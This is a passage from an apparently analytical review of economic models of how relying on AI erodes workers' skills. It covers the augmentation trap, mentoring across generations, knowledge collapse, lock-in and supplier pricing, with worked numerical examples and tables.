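Giving AI slightly more of the work raises today's output at a rate of 1 − 2u. It also reduces skill at a rate of κP, or 0.3. Each unit of skill is worth 1 ÷ (δ + κ), or 2.5, because it produces one unit of output a year, which fades at rate κ and which the worker discounts at rate δ. The cost is therefore 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75. The worker does best by using AI until the gain has fallen to that level:

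u = (α − κP ÷ (δ + κ)) ÷ 2γ = (1 − 0.75) ÷ 2 = 0.125

Output rises at once from 1.00 to 1.11. Skill then declines towards 0.875, and output drops below its original level after about seven years, eventually settling at 0.98.

Suppose instead that a manager with a discount rate of 0.5 decides. Caosun and Aral equate a rate of 0.33 with a tenure of three years, so 0.5 corresponds to a tenure of about two years. The table compares the choices.

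| | No AI | Worker decides | Manager decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work given to AI | 0 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| Output at the start | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Years until output falls below 1.00 | – | 7 | 4 |
| Final skill | 1.00 | 0.875 | 0.69 |
| Final output | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| All future output, discounted at the worker's rate | 10.00 | 10.16 | 9.80 |

A worker who decides for themselves knows that output will end up 2 percent lower, which Caosun and Aral call a steady-state loss, but considers the seven better years before then worth it. The worker has made no mistake, and nobody else has a reason to intervene.

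The manager's choice leaves the worker worse off than if AI had never been available, an outcome Caosun and Aral call the augmentation trap. The manager hasn't miscalculated, because at a discount rate of 0.5 the same path is worth 10 percent more than working without AI. In this example, the worker falls into the trap whenever the manager's discount rate is above 0.3.

Competition can make patience harder to maintain. A company that followed the worker's preference would produce less than one run by the impatient manager for nearly three years before overtaking it. Investors who judged the two on their first two years' results would wrongly favour the impatient manager's company.

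### Other ways into the trap

A manager who is as patient as the worker can still cause the trap by ignoring what skill is worth to the worker outside the job, such as help in finding another employer. In the example, the worker is worse off under such a manager if each unit of skill brings them more than a sixth of a unit a year in these outside benefits. A programmer in a city with many employers is more likely to be worse off in this way than one in a company town, but can also resist more easily by threatening to leave.

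Caosun and Aral prove that workers who choose for themselves never fall into the trap, but the proof assumes that they foresee the skill loss. If the worker in the example considered only today's output, they would give half of the work to AI. Output would start at 1.25 and end at 0.75, and all future output would be worth 8.75 to the worker, less than under the impatient manager. Caosun and Aral say that awareness of skill loss doesn't prevent it, because informed people still accept some. But in this example, awareness would raise final output from 0.75 to 0.98, so telling people about the risk could be very useful if most don't know about it.

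If managers know that workers are losing skill but don't care, their incentives have to change. Caosun and Aral suggest tying part of a manager's bonus to how well the team can work several years later. This requires regular tests without AI, because output looks good in the early years whether or not skill is declining. They also propose an experiment in which a firm randomly gives some managers short-term bonuses and others long-term ones. If the model is right, workers whose managers get short-term bonuses should use more AI and lose more skill.

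The model also treats output as the worker's income. If the employer instead kept the early gains and later cut pay as skill declined, workers would be worse off even under a patient manager.

### When novices and experts drift apart

When β is above 1, skilled workers gain more from AI and so use it more. Heavy use then erodes their skill, which makes AI less useful to them, so they use it less and regain skill. Workers with the same potential end up at the same skill level.

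When β is below 1, the least skilled use AI most. Their skill falls, which gives them more reason to rely on AI, while experts use it little and keep practising. If this effect is strong enough, the two groups never converge.

Caosun and Aral illustrate this with workers whose potential is 5 and who learn slowly (κ = 0.1), with α = 2.5, β = 0.3 and γ = 1. If everyone chooses the AI use that maximises today's output, AI's share of the work is u = 1.25 − 0.35S, where S is the worker's skill. A worker with a skill of 1.5 gives AI 72.5 percent of the work. That share can sustain a skill of only 1.375, so the worker's skill drops and AI use rises further. A worker with a skill of 2 gives AI 55 percent, which can sustain a skill of 2.25, so skill rises and AI use falls. Workers below the tipping point of 1.67 eventually lose all their skill, while those above it reach their full potential.

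Caosun and Aral give this same tipping point for a discount rate of 0.1, but it applies only to people who ignore the future. A worker with no skill who relied entirely on AI would produce 1.5 a year, which has a present value of 15 at that rate. Practising without AI would have a present value of 25, so a patient novice would choose to learn that way. Relying entirely on AI is the better of these two options only at discount rates above about 23 percent. In this example, short-sightedness again causes the permanent split, and keeping AI from beginners for a while could prevent it.

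The evidence for this part of the model is limited. To approximate β, Caosun and Aral used ratings of how much judgement each occupation requires. The ratings correctly separated three experiments in which AI helped weaker workers most from two in which it helped stronger ones. This supports the idea that AI's benefits depend on skill in some jobs more than in others, but it doesn't test whether workers lose skill.

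Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, reach a similar result from different assumptions. In their model, people build skill through effort and choose how much effort to make. Better AI raises output at every skill level but also leads people to make less effort, so fewer become skilled and average output can fall. Suppose AI raises a skilled worker's output from 10 to 11 and an unskilled worker's from 5 to 7, while the skilled share of the workforce falls from 80 to 40 percent. Average output then falls from 9 to 8.6. They also find that workers can split into high-skill and low-skill groups if some are better than others at judging unreliable AI output.

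### Keeping people ready for when AI fails

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm whose AI can break down, unlike the AI in Caosun and Aral's model. The AI already does the job better than the firm's workers, so their main value is to take over when it fails. Suppose the AI completes 90 percent of tasks correctly when it works, and a worker alone completes 50 percent. Keeping the worker fully involved might lower the share completed correctly to 70 percent. The firm accepts this drop only if the workers' practice will make up for it in later failures.

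More reliable AI weakens the case for practice because the firm needs the worker's skill less often. It also makes skill harder to maintain, because workers get fewer chances to handle failures themselves. In the model, the share of the work that must pass through workers to keep their skill steady is

f ÷ (f + ℓp)

where p is the chance that AI fails, f is the speed of forgetting and ℓ is the speed of learning. With f at 0.3 and ℓ at 0.5, workers must be involved in 60 percent of the work if AI fails 40 percent of the time. If it fails 10 percent of the time, they must be involved in 86 percent, and if it fails 1 percent of the time, in 98 percent.

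Firms therefore invest less in skill when they expect fewer failures. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, AI fails 45 percent of the time at first. If the firm expects this rate to fall to 35 percent, it aims for workers who can complete about 25 percent of tasks alone. If it expects a failure rate of 30 percent, it aims for only 8 percent of tasks, and if it expects a rate below about 10 percent, it invests nothing. A more capable AI doesn't change the decision unless it also fails less often.

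These numbers are illustrative. The failure rates are high for software that a firm would trust to work alone, but they include cases the AI can't handle as well as outages. The firm considers only its own revenue and wages, so a hospital that bore only part of the harm to patients would keep less skill in reserve than society needs.

### Workers who may leave

A firm has even less reason to maintain skills that its workers can take to a competitor. Suppose keeping a worker in practice costs $8,000 in output this year and adds $12,000 next year, and two firms each expect half of their workers to move to the other. A firm that pays for practice gets back an average of only $6,000 per worker, while its rival gains the other $6,000 without paying anything. If both firms paid, each would come out $4,000 ahead per worker, but neither has a reason to pay because its own spending returns $2,000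 less per worker than it costs.

Singh and colleagues prove that mobility can reduce investment in this way when workers care little about what a job will teach them. If workers care a great deal, a firm can attract them by offering practice, so competition for staff may protect skill. The firm then directs practice towards its more skilled workers, because further improvement raises their future pay the most. Without mobility, it would focus practice on the least skilled, who are the cheapest to bring up to a useful level.

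Two identical firms can end up with different policies. In one numerical example, the firm that builds skill earns 7.47 per worker, and the other, which relies on that firm's training, earns 7.73.

In an older theory by the economist Gary Becker, workers who will benefit from portable skills can pay for them by accepting lower wages while they learn. In the $8,000 example, a worker who expected to earn more later might accept a pay cut of $3,000, and the firm would then gain $1,000 by providing the practice. Singh and colleagues rule this out by assuming that all firms pay the same wage for the same skill. They report similar results when firms can add a bonus, but a bonus is different from a pay cut during training. The equal-wage assumption fits employers with fixed salary bands better than it fits apprenticeships.

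### Why measured gains can be too high

In *Skill atrophy and AI productivity measurement*, Bondi and Johnson (2026) argue that standard estimates overstate AI's net effect on productivity. According to Aouad and colleagues, Bondi and Johnson show that randomised trials and studies that follow workers over time can produce different results because AI users lose skill or because workers learn from one another.

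Caosun and Aral's equations imply that greater skill loss can make AI look more valuable. When the worker in the first example has settled at a skill of 0.875, output is 0.98 with AI and 0.875 without it. A company that compared days with and without AI would conclude that AI raises output by 12.5 percent, although output is 2 percent lower than before the company adopted it. Under the impatient manager, the same comparison would show a gain of 31 percent, although output has fallen by 10 percent.

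A short trial would correctly measure the immediate gain of 11 percent in the first example but end before the decline. Comparing AI users with colleagues who don't use it can also mislead if the colleagues previously learned from those users. If AI users' output settles at 0.98 and their colleagues' falls from 1.00 to 0.96 because the colleagues learn less, AI seems to raise output by 2 percent even though both groups produce less than before.

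Economic projections usually assume that cost savings measured in short trials will last. To avoid this error, a study would have to spend years comparing AI users with similar people who had neither used AI nor worked alongside its users.

### How much depends on the skill equation

Caosun and Aral assume that people forget as fast as they learn. They note that unequal rates leave the general pattern unchanged, but the outcome in a particular case can change a great deal. The table repeats the earlier example with the learning rate fixed at 0.3 and three rates of forgetting.

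| Rate of forgetting | AI use, worker decides | Final output | AI use, manager decides | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.26 | 1.04 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.82 |

If forgetting is slow, AI raises output permanently when the worker decides how much to use it, and does no lasting damage when the manager decides. Who decides matters most when forgetting is fast, because a patient worker then doesn't use AI at all, while the impatient manager still gives it a fifth of the work.

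The available evidence doesn't show which row is realistic. At a rate of 0.3, three months of total reliance would reduce skill by 7 percent. That is about a third of the fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate, though lost skill may not explain all of that fall.

The equation also assumes that people learn nothing while they use AI. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026), people learn slowly with AI and much faster without it. If the learning rate with AI were 0.1, a worker in Caosun and Aral's model who delegated everything to AI would keep a quarter of their potential instead of losing it all.

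People may also learn new skills, such as how to direct an AI system or check its work. In the first example, a new skill would cancel the long-run loss if it raised output by 2 percent when the worker decides, or by about 10 percent of the original output when the manager decides. *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, links recent productivity growth at firms that invest in AI to knowledge that their staff build up through experience. But it measures investment by counting jobs that require AI skills, so it provides little evidence about people who only use AI to do their usual work.

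Which tasks people give to AI may matter more than how many. In *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) model a worker who faces a random mix of training tasks, repetitive tasks and new problems. A low-skilled worker earns 10 points for doing a training task by hand and 15 for leaving it to AI, but doing it by hand gives the worker a 30 percent chance of becoming highly skilled. A highly skilled worker earns 100 points for a new problem, compared with 1 if AI handles it.

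With these numbers, low-skilled workers do best by practising on the training tasks and leaving the repetitive ones to AI. If most tasks were repetitive, they could give most of their work to AI and still improve. In Caosun and Aral's model, by contrast, workers with the same potential who give AI the same share of work end up with the same skill.

### If AI keeps improving

The strongest objection to these models is that AI may improve faster than workers lose skills. Singh and colleagues report that AI wrote about half of Google's new code in late 2025 and three quarters in 2026, and that engineers approved it. In Caosun and Aral's main example, skill takes 2.3 years to move halfway to its new level, while AI's contribution, α, stays constant.

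A higher α can turn the long-run loss into a gain. If α were 1.5 instead of 1, a worker who decides for themselves would give AI 37.5 percent of the work. Their skill would fall to 0.63, but output would settle at 1.05. At an α of 2.75, the worker would give AI all the work and lose all skill, but output would be 1.75. Even if the AI failed a tenth of the time and the worker produced nothing during those failures, average output would still be almost 1.6.

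The lost skill still has value. When β is 1, a fully skilled worker using the same AI would produce 2.75 instead of 1.75. Skill adds nothing to production only if AI does all the work equally well for everyone, which requires β to be 0. Workers who expect better AI have a reason to practise less now if β is below 1 and they expect to leave much more of the work to AI. They have no such reason when β is 1, because each unit of skill will add as much to output as before.

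People who stop practising too early may be slow to recover their skills. In the model, a worker who had lost all skill would regain only 45 percent of their potential after two years of unaided work.

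## Skill loss across generations and whole populations

A worker who stops practising also affects other people. Experienced accountants train the beginners who work beside them, programmers who publish their solutions help others with the same problem, and AI developers train their models on records of skilled work. Workers get little of this benefit themselves, so even those who foresee their own skill loss perfectly may use more AI than is best for everyone.

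### Who beginners learn from

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models knowledge that people acquire only by working with someone who has it, such as a banker's sense of which figures in a proposal look wrong. In the model, people spend the first half of their careers as beginners and the second half as experts. A beginner acquires the skill of the expert who employed them. Each expert needs several beginners for routine tasks, so the best experts pass their skill on to several successors and average skill rises with each generation.

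Suppose there are as many beginners as experts, and each expert needs three beginners. The best third of experts then employ all the beginners. If AI takes over a third of the beginners' work, each expert needs only two. The best third of experts now employ two thirds of the beginners, and the rest work for less skilled experts. Every beginner still has a job, but a third of them learn from someone less skilled than before and will have less to teach when they become experts.

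In the long run, output grows in each generation by a factor of

n^θ

where n is the number of beginners per expert and θ measures how far the best experts stand above the rest. With θ at 0.25 and generations of 20 years, a fall in n from three to two lowers growth from 1.4 to 0.9 percent a year. Output still rises at first, because machines do the routine tasks better and the released beginners allow more experts to produce. The formula depends on an assumption that there are always some experts far better than the rest. If skill is less unequal at the top, long-run growth in the model is zero with or without AI.

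The market can cause this slowdown even when the slowdown does more harm than good. Suppose a leading lawyer can save $30,000 by replacing a trainee with AI, and the training would have raised the trainee's later income by $100,000. The trainee would pay $40,000 to keep the position but has no savings, and a bank can't repossess a skill if the trainee doesn't repay a loan. Trainees can offer only their work in exchange for training, and AI has made that work less valuable.

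AI could also improve training. If it saved experts enough time to take on more projects, the best experts might employ more beginners. New kinds of work for beginners would have the same effect. Automating tasks that teach beginners nothing would not harm their learning.

Some evidence supports parts of this account. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues of office closures at a large company. Young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms adopting generative AI reduced junior employment by 9 percent relative to other firms, while senior employment didn't change. But nobody has yet tracked whether the affected juniors end up with less skilled mentors, the step that slows growth in the model.

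### What fewer entry-level jobs could cost

In an earlier version of the paper, from September 2025, Ide estimated the effect of having fewer entry-level positions. Each generation's knowledge grows by a factor of (L + ν)^θ, where L is beginners' contact with experts and ν is what people discover independently. Ide's inputs imply that L is about 0.93 and ν is about 1.28. With θ at 0.5, knowledge grows 49 percent per 20-year generation, or 2 percent a year.

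Ide then assumed that AI would eliminate 5 or 30 percent of entry-level positions, roughly the adoption rates in Acemoglu's projection and in Aghion and Bunel's. Annual growth falls by 0.05 percentage points in the first case and 0.35 in the second. The table compares output with what it would have been without AI.

| | 5% of positions lost | 30% of positions lost |
|---|---|---|
| Output in 2035, when AI arrives | +0.7% | +7% |
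| Gain disappears by | 2050 | 2055 |
| Output in 2100 | −2.7% | −14.2% |
| Output after 2055 if positions recover by then | −0.4% | −0.01% |

Ide describes the exercise as "neither a formal calibration nor a forecast". Its long-run losses follow from its assumptions, since slower growth eventually outweighs any one-time gain. The exercise also leaves out any help AI gives to discovery. Under the same formula, a 4 percent rise in ν would cancel the slowdown in the milder case, and a 22 percent rise would cancel it in the more severe one.

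### How shared knowledge could collapse

People learn much from one another without a mentor. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who studies a difficult case learns about the patient and adds a little to what all doctors know, but the doctor's reward comes from treating the patient well. If AI supplies advice about the patient, the doctor has less reason to study the case, and medicine loses that addition to general knowledge.

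General knowledge also goes out of date, because new diseases and treatments appear. The model measures it by its precision, X, which changes from one period to the next according to

next X = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ (X + E) + d)

E is what people's effort adds to general knowledge, X, and d is how much the world changes. With d at 0.25, an E of 2 keeps X at 2, and people judge the general situation correctly 84 percent of the time. If AI halves E, X falls towards 1.56 and people are right 79 percent of the time. X may then fall further, because people with less general knowledge gain less from studying a case and so reduce their effort.

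Whether this ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1 percent. The critical value is 4. When general knowledge is already very scarce, halving it reduces the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, people only halve their effort, which is more than maintenance requires, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they cut effort to an eighth, which is too little, and knowledge gradually disappears.

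Above an elasticity of 4, the outcome also depends on the AI's accuracy. Up to a certain accuracy, a society keeps its general knowledge if it starts above a tipping point and loses all of it if it starts below. More accurate AI raises this tipping point. Past that level of accuracy, general knowledge disappears wherever the society starts. Below an elasticity of 4, there is no tipping point, but more accurate AI still leaves people with less general knowledge.

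### Why better advice can make people worse off

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that advice about a case is worthless to someone without general knowledge. Suppose a treatment works only if the doctor is right about both the disease and the patient. Without AI, doctors are right about the disease 84 percent of the time and about the patient 70 percent of the time, so 59 percent of treatments work. Moderately accurate AI might lower the first figure to 80 percent and raise the second to 85 percent, so 68 percent of treatments would work. If extremely accurate AI lowered the first to 50 percent and raised the second to 99 percent, only about half would work.

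Welfare in the model is therefore highest at an intermediate accuracy, and Acemoglu and colleagues propose a policy in two phases. First, a regulator withholds personalised AI advice until general knowledge has recovered. Then it allows the advice again but adds random errors to keep its accuracy at the best level. A society with plenty of general knowledge can skip the first phase, but one whose general knowledge has fallen too far can't recover even without AI.

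The case for this policy has two weaknesses. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an infinite future, so welfare lost during a temporary ban doesn't count, however long the ban lasts. The second phase also leaves little room for error. When a large community shares its knowledge, the best accuracy is at least 80 percent of the level that causes complete collapse, if collapse is possible at all. A regulator who overestimated the collapse level by a quarter could therefore set the cap high enough to cause the collapse it was meant to prevent.

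Sharing human knowledge more widely is safer because, in the model, it always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. For example, hospitals could publish more of their unusual cases.

### Unmeasured effort and missing generations

The collapse prediction's main weakness is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call it the model's pivotal unknown. An elasticity of 4 is high, since a 10 percent cut in the reward would then reduce effort by about a third. Compulsory training and professional standards would keep the elasticity lower in fields such as medicine.

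The critical value of 4 also comes from assumed equations, in which contributions to general knowledge are proportional to effort. If contributions instead rise with the square root of effort, a small amount of effort adds more and the critical value becomes 8.

The closest evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. The fall suggests AI can reduce public contributions, but the elasticity can't be calculated from it because nobody knows how much ChatGPT reduced the reward for working out an answer. Kallel and El Louadi add that programmers may have moved their discussions to private chats and company websites. Programmers may also be using the time they save to solve harder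 problems and publish the results, in which case shared knowledge could grow.

Another objection is that everyone in the model is alike and makes decisions for a single period. Robbins points out in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that real societies include older experts who teach, correct errors and maintain standards for their own reasons. AI advice about particular cases doesn't remove those reasons, so general knowledge would never fall to zero.

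The objection rules out complete collapse but not a steep decline. In the example above, if older experts supplied a twentieth of the original contributions and everyone else stopped, X would settle at 0.58 instead of 2. People would then be right about the general situation 56 percent of the time, down from 84 percent. Older experts were once beginners too, so if today's beginners learn less, fewer people will be able to fill this role in thirty years.

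AI could supply some general knowledge, and already does in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as formal mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues show that this also keeps general knowledge from falling to zero, though more accurate personal advice still reduces it.

### Why AI may be too cheap

The knowledge-collapse model assumes that AI's advice stays equally accurate however little people know. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) drops this assumption by modeling an AI that learns from records of workers' past decisions. Workers add new information to those records when they work unaided, but when they leave the work to AI, they mostly add copies of information it already had. As these copies fill the records, the AI becomes less useful to everyone.

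The price of AI doesn't include this damage. Suppose a report costs $10 to produce with AI and $12 in the writer's time without it. If losing one human-written report makes AI worth a total of $3 less to all its other users, the AI version costs society $13, but the writer still chooses it because it costs them only $10. A supplier with market power might charge more than its own costs, which would unintentionally correct some of the underpricing.

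Workers in this model also learn much more slowly when they rely heavily on AI. As in Caosun and Aral's model, workers above a tipping point become experts and those below it come to depend on AI. In this model, those below it become dependent because their careers are too short for relearning to be worthwhile.

Cai set the model's parameters to match wage growth over people's careers, staff turnover and early evidence on AI use. The table compares the market outcome with the choices of a planner who takes into account the damage to the data. New workers arrive with a wide range of skills in one version and all start at the lowest skill level in the other.

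| | Mixed skills: market | Mixed skills: planner | All beginners: market | All beginners: planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average AI use (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Average skill | 20.3 | 23.8 | 16.8 | 21.7 |
| Long-run gain in lifetime welfare | – | 7.2% | – | 11.8% |
| Gain including the transition | – | 1.5% | – | 0.3% |

The gains shrink when Cai includes the transition because people produce less while they rebuild their skills. Preventing the loss may therefore be much better than reversing it. The planner also leaves some workers dependent on AI, since the least skilled would need so long to retrain that the benefits over their remaining careers wouldn't make up for it.

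More efficient AI doesn't remove the problem. If AI could learn twenty times as efficiently from the same data, average use in the all-beginners market would rise from 0.88 to 0.99, and almost all new records would be copies. The planner would improve long-run yearly welfare by 37 percent instead of 12 percent.

The wage and turnover data describe the economy before AI. There is much weaker evidence for the effect of heavy AI use on learning, and the predicted effect on the quality of future data comes largely from the model's equations. Cai expects the problem to be most serious in work such as medicine, law and business strategy, where results arrive late and are hard to judge. It should matter less where events later reveal the correct answer. The next day's weather, for example, is equally good data whether a person or an AI forecast it.

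### Two stable states

Skill loss can also make AI use hard to reverse when people copy one another. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of this in which people work either alone or with AI and tend to imitate others who earn more. People who work alone earn an amount equal to their skill, which rises towards 1 with practice and falls towards 0 with AI use. People who use AI all earn the same amount, which falls as more of them produce similar work with it.

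The population can settle either in a state where most people are skilled and have little reason to use AI, or in one where most have lost their skill and have little reason to stop using it. Both states are possible only if the loss of skill outweighs the penalty for producing similar work.

In one example, AI use stays low until AI is worth about 0.925, and then most people adopt it. They don't return to unaided work until its value falls to about 0.325. At any value between the two, a population can therefore be in either state, depending on its past. AI that produces more varied work weakens the penalty for similarity, which makes widespread use even harder to reverse.

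These limits come from a simplified version in which people who work without AI have only the population's average skill. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, shows that the distribution of skill matters because people decide whether to copy those who work without AI based on what those particular workers earn.

In Lambiotte's simulations, populations that look identical on average can end up in opposite states. To see how this could happen, suppose AI is worth 0.6 and two towns each have an average skill of 0.5, with half the people in each using AI. In the first town, everyone has a skill of 0.5, so AI users earn more and AI use spreads. In the second, people who work alone have a skill of 0.9 and AI users have 0.1, so those who work alone earn more and AI use starts to fall.

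### How a period of low prices can last

People who give up AI after relying on it for years start with almost no skill, and others will copy them only once they have relearned enough to earn more than AI users. In Lambiotte's basic model, the threshold below which AI's value must fall for a population to return to unaided work therefore depends on how quickly people relearn, not on how quickly they forgot. In one example, this threshold is 0.32. Doubling the speed of learning raises it to 0.49, so good retraining makes AI use easier to reverse.

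A temporary discount can leave a population dependent on AI after the discount ends. Suppose AI's work is worth 1.2 and costs 0.4 to use. Its net value is 0.8, so experts who earn 1 on their own don't adopt it. The supplier then cuts the price to 0.1 for several years. The net value rises to 1.1, everyone adopts AI, and their skills fade. When the price returns to 0.4, nobody goes back to working without AI, because they would do so only if its net value fell below 0.32. The supplier could raise the price to almost 0.88, more than twice the original level, without losing its users.

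Neither model is fitted to data on AI use, so these limits aren't estimates for any real market. Both models assume that people copy high earners without considering whether they have the skill to do the same work, and that AI is equally useful to experts and novices. People who planned ahead might keep practising during the discount, and an employer might pay for retraining afterwards. But the basic mechanism behind lock-in requires only that skill fades with AI use, takes time to rebuild and affects whether people choose to work without AI.

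### Keeping a fifth of the work

A rule that people must do some work without AI could prevent such a decline. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) simulated a requirement to do 20 percent of tasks unaided. The simulated people kept 92 percent more ability than they did without the rule. For example, if their ability would otherwise have fallen to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule would have kept it at about 0.58.

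In the model, ability H changes according to

change in H = a(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD

where D is the share of work people give to AI, a is the speed of learning and b is the speed of forgetting. People give AI more work when it is better than they are and when others do the same. Unlike in Caosun and Aral's skill equation, learning here also depends on existing ability, so people who have lost nearly all of it recover extremely slowly. Park and colleagues assume this form, which is hard to square with how quickly people usually relearn forgotten skills.

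The amount of protection depends heavily on how fast people learn and how fast they forget. If people always gave AI 80 percent of their work and learned ten times as fast as they forgot, the equation implies that they would keep about 61 percent of their full ability. If they learned only four times as fast, they would keep about 10 percent. Requiring people to do 20 percent of their work themselves could therefore be enough in one occupation and nearly useless in another.

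In the simulations, average human ability also falls sharply when AI reaches about 85 percent of expert ability. It is above 0.80 when AI is below 80 percent, but falls to 0.59 at 85 percent and 0.16 at 90 percent. By Park and colleagues' comparison of test scores, GPT-4 passed the 85 percent mark in March 2023. Studies since then show no general collapse, as unaided performance fell in some and rose in others. Test scores may overstate how much of a job AI can do, or the decline may take many years.

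Park and colleagues estimated the speed of forgetting separately for school mathematics, colonoscopy, navigation and flying, each from a single observed decline. Any curve with one adjustable number can pass through one point, so fitting these declines doesn't test the equation. The mathematics figure measures missed learning rather than forgetting. For pilots, they treated a 38 percent failure rate on certain tasks as a 38 percent loss of ability.

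They also fitted the model to 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet access in place of the share of work given to AI. The match was close, but the scores run from 2003 to 2022, so they provide almost no evidence about generative AI. Schools also changed in many other ways as the internet spread. And a gradual fall in scores can't confirm that ability would suddenly collapse at a particular level of AI.

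Employers could test the 20 percent rule by randomly assigning teams to do 0, 10, 20 or 40 percent of their work without AI, and testing everyone's unaided performance over several years. The kind of practice would matter too. Simulator sessions can keep a pilot ready for an emergency, but solving real cases alongside a beginner and publishing the results would also maintain the skills and knowledge that other people depend on.

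## Adding concentration and skill loss to one projection

A supplier that charges a high price for AI reduces the gain from adopting it, but also leaves people with more work to practise on. Which effect is larger depends on how much skill people lose and how much they still need that skill. The projection below combines both effects. Its numbers are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates.

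### Two kinds of work and two prices

A hypothetical economy spends $100 on labour, including $10 on paperwork and $10 on customer enquiries. AI can do the paperwork at 60% of the human cost and answer the enquiries at 80%. Only people can do the other $80 of work.

If suppliers sell AI at cost, firms use it for both paperwork and enquiries. They save $4 on paperwork and $2 on enquiries, a gain of 6 percent of labour cost. With a markup of 1.3, AI's price rises to 0.78 of the human cost for paperwork and 1.04 for enquiries, so firms keep using people to answer enquiries. The total gain falls to $4, of which firms keep $2.20 and the supplier gets $1.80.

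Under Caosun and Aral's skill equation, people eventually lose a share of their skill equal to the share of work they give to AI. This loss is 20 percent in the competitive market and 10 percent in the concentrated one. A fraction f of it carries over to the tasks people still do. For example, f is close to 0 for an accountant who leaves expense claims to AI and probably advises clients as well as before. If a doctor lets AI read half of the scans, f is close to 1 because reading the other half takes the same skill.

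In the competitive market, people still do $80 of work, and the skill loss costs 0.20 × f × 80 = 16f. In the concentrated market they do $90 of work and lose 0.10 × f × 90 = 9f. The net gains, as percentages of labour cost, are therefore:

competitive market: 6 − 16f

concentrated market: 4 − 9f

The concentrated market does better once f exceeds about 0.29, because the markup works like a tax that happens to stop the less valuable use of AI, answering enquiries. Giving enquiries to AI saves only $2 but doubles the skill loss. The extra loss adds $8f to the cost of the remaining $80 of work and removes the $1f that people would have lost by answering enquiries with reduced skill, for a net cost of $7f. Paperwork saves twice as much for about the same loss of skill, so it is worth giving to AI until f reaches 0.44.

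The competitive market still leads at first, because skill fades slowly. If skill fades at the speed in Caosun and Aral's example and f is 0.4, the concentrated market overtakes it after about four years. Someone who discounts the future therefore needs a larger f to prefer the concentrated market. The threshold is 0.33 at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, 0.38 at 10 percent, and 0.76 for a manager who discounts at 50 percent.

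### Who gains from the markup

When f is 0.4, AI produces a total gain of $0.40 in the concentrated market and a total loss of $0.40 in the competitive one. But in the concentrated market, the supplier makes $1.80 while users lose $1.40. Users are better off with cheap AI until f reaches 0.54, and by then they lose from AI in either market, so they never both benefit from AI and prefer to pay the markup. If the supplier is foreign, the same is true of the country as a whole.

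A tax can protect skill at less cost to users. If the government taxed only the use of AI for enquiries, people would go on answering them, and users would keep the full $4 saving on paperwork. Firms that foresaw the skill loss and bore all of it would leave enquiries to people even without a tax.

The markup of 1.3 is an assumption. With only two kinds of work, a supplier that charged the same markup on both would earn more at 1.25, the most firms would accept for enquiries, or at almost 1.67, where firms would use AI only for paperwork. The example is more realistic if AI's cost ranges evenly from 0.5 to 0.9 of the human cost across the same $20 of work. AI sold at cost still saves $6, and a monopolist's most profitable markup is about 1.37. At 1.3, firms give AI 13 percent of the work, and the concentrated market does better once f exceeds 0.25.

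Market power protects skill only if the supplier can't charge a different price for each task. If it can, it will price each task just under the human cost, and firms will adopt AI for all $20 of work. The supplier then takes nearly all of the $6, and users bear the full skill loss of 16f.

### When AI is withdrawn

If AI goes down without warning and nobody can take over its work, the competitive economy loses $20 of work for as long as the outage lasts, and the concentrated one loses $10. If AI is unavailable 1 percent of the time, the competitive economy loses 0.2 percent of labour cost a year and the concentrated one loses 0.1 percent. The break-even value of f then falls only from 0.29 to 0.27. If each dollar of stopped work also delays $2 of other work, the break-even value falls to 0.24.

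A permanent withdrawal is rarer but more expensive. If people have to relearn the work from nothing, at the speed in Caosun and Aral's example, the lost work adds up to $67 in the competitive economy and $33 in the concentrated one. With a 1 percent chance of withdrawal each year, the expected annual costs are 0.67 and 0.33 percent of labour cost, over three times the cost of the outages.

Concentration among suppliers can also make withdrawal of AI more likely to harm users, because customers of a single supplier cannot switch when it fails. If several suppliers run unrelated models, users can switch, and AI might be unavailable to them only 0.1 percent of the time. Outage losses in the competitive economy then fall from 0.2 to 0.02 percent of labour cost, below those in the concentrated economy, and the break-even f rises to 0.30.

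A reserve of skilled people is also useful when staff leave. Yang and colleagues model a firm whose senior workers produce 30 a year with AI, while junior workers cost 3 and add nothing while the seniors stay. The seniors have a 7 percent chance of leaving each period, and the firm can't hire replacements from outside. It does best by employing juniors and having them work without AI, so that they are ready to take over sooner. These numbers are illustrative too, but they show that a firm may be willing to pay for practice even if its AI never fails.

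### Harm to others

Now suppose that each dollar of work given to AI does 25 cents of harm to outsiders, for example by exposing their private data. Using AI for enquiries saves only 20 cents per dollar, so society would be better off leaving them to people even if nobody lost any skill. Firms will do so only if

AI's price + internalised share × harm > human cost

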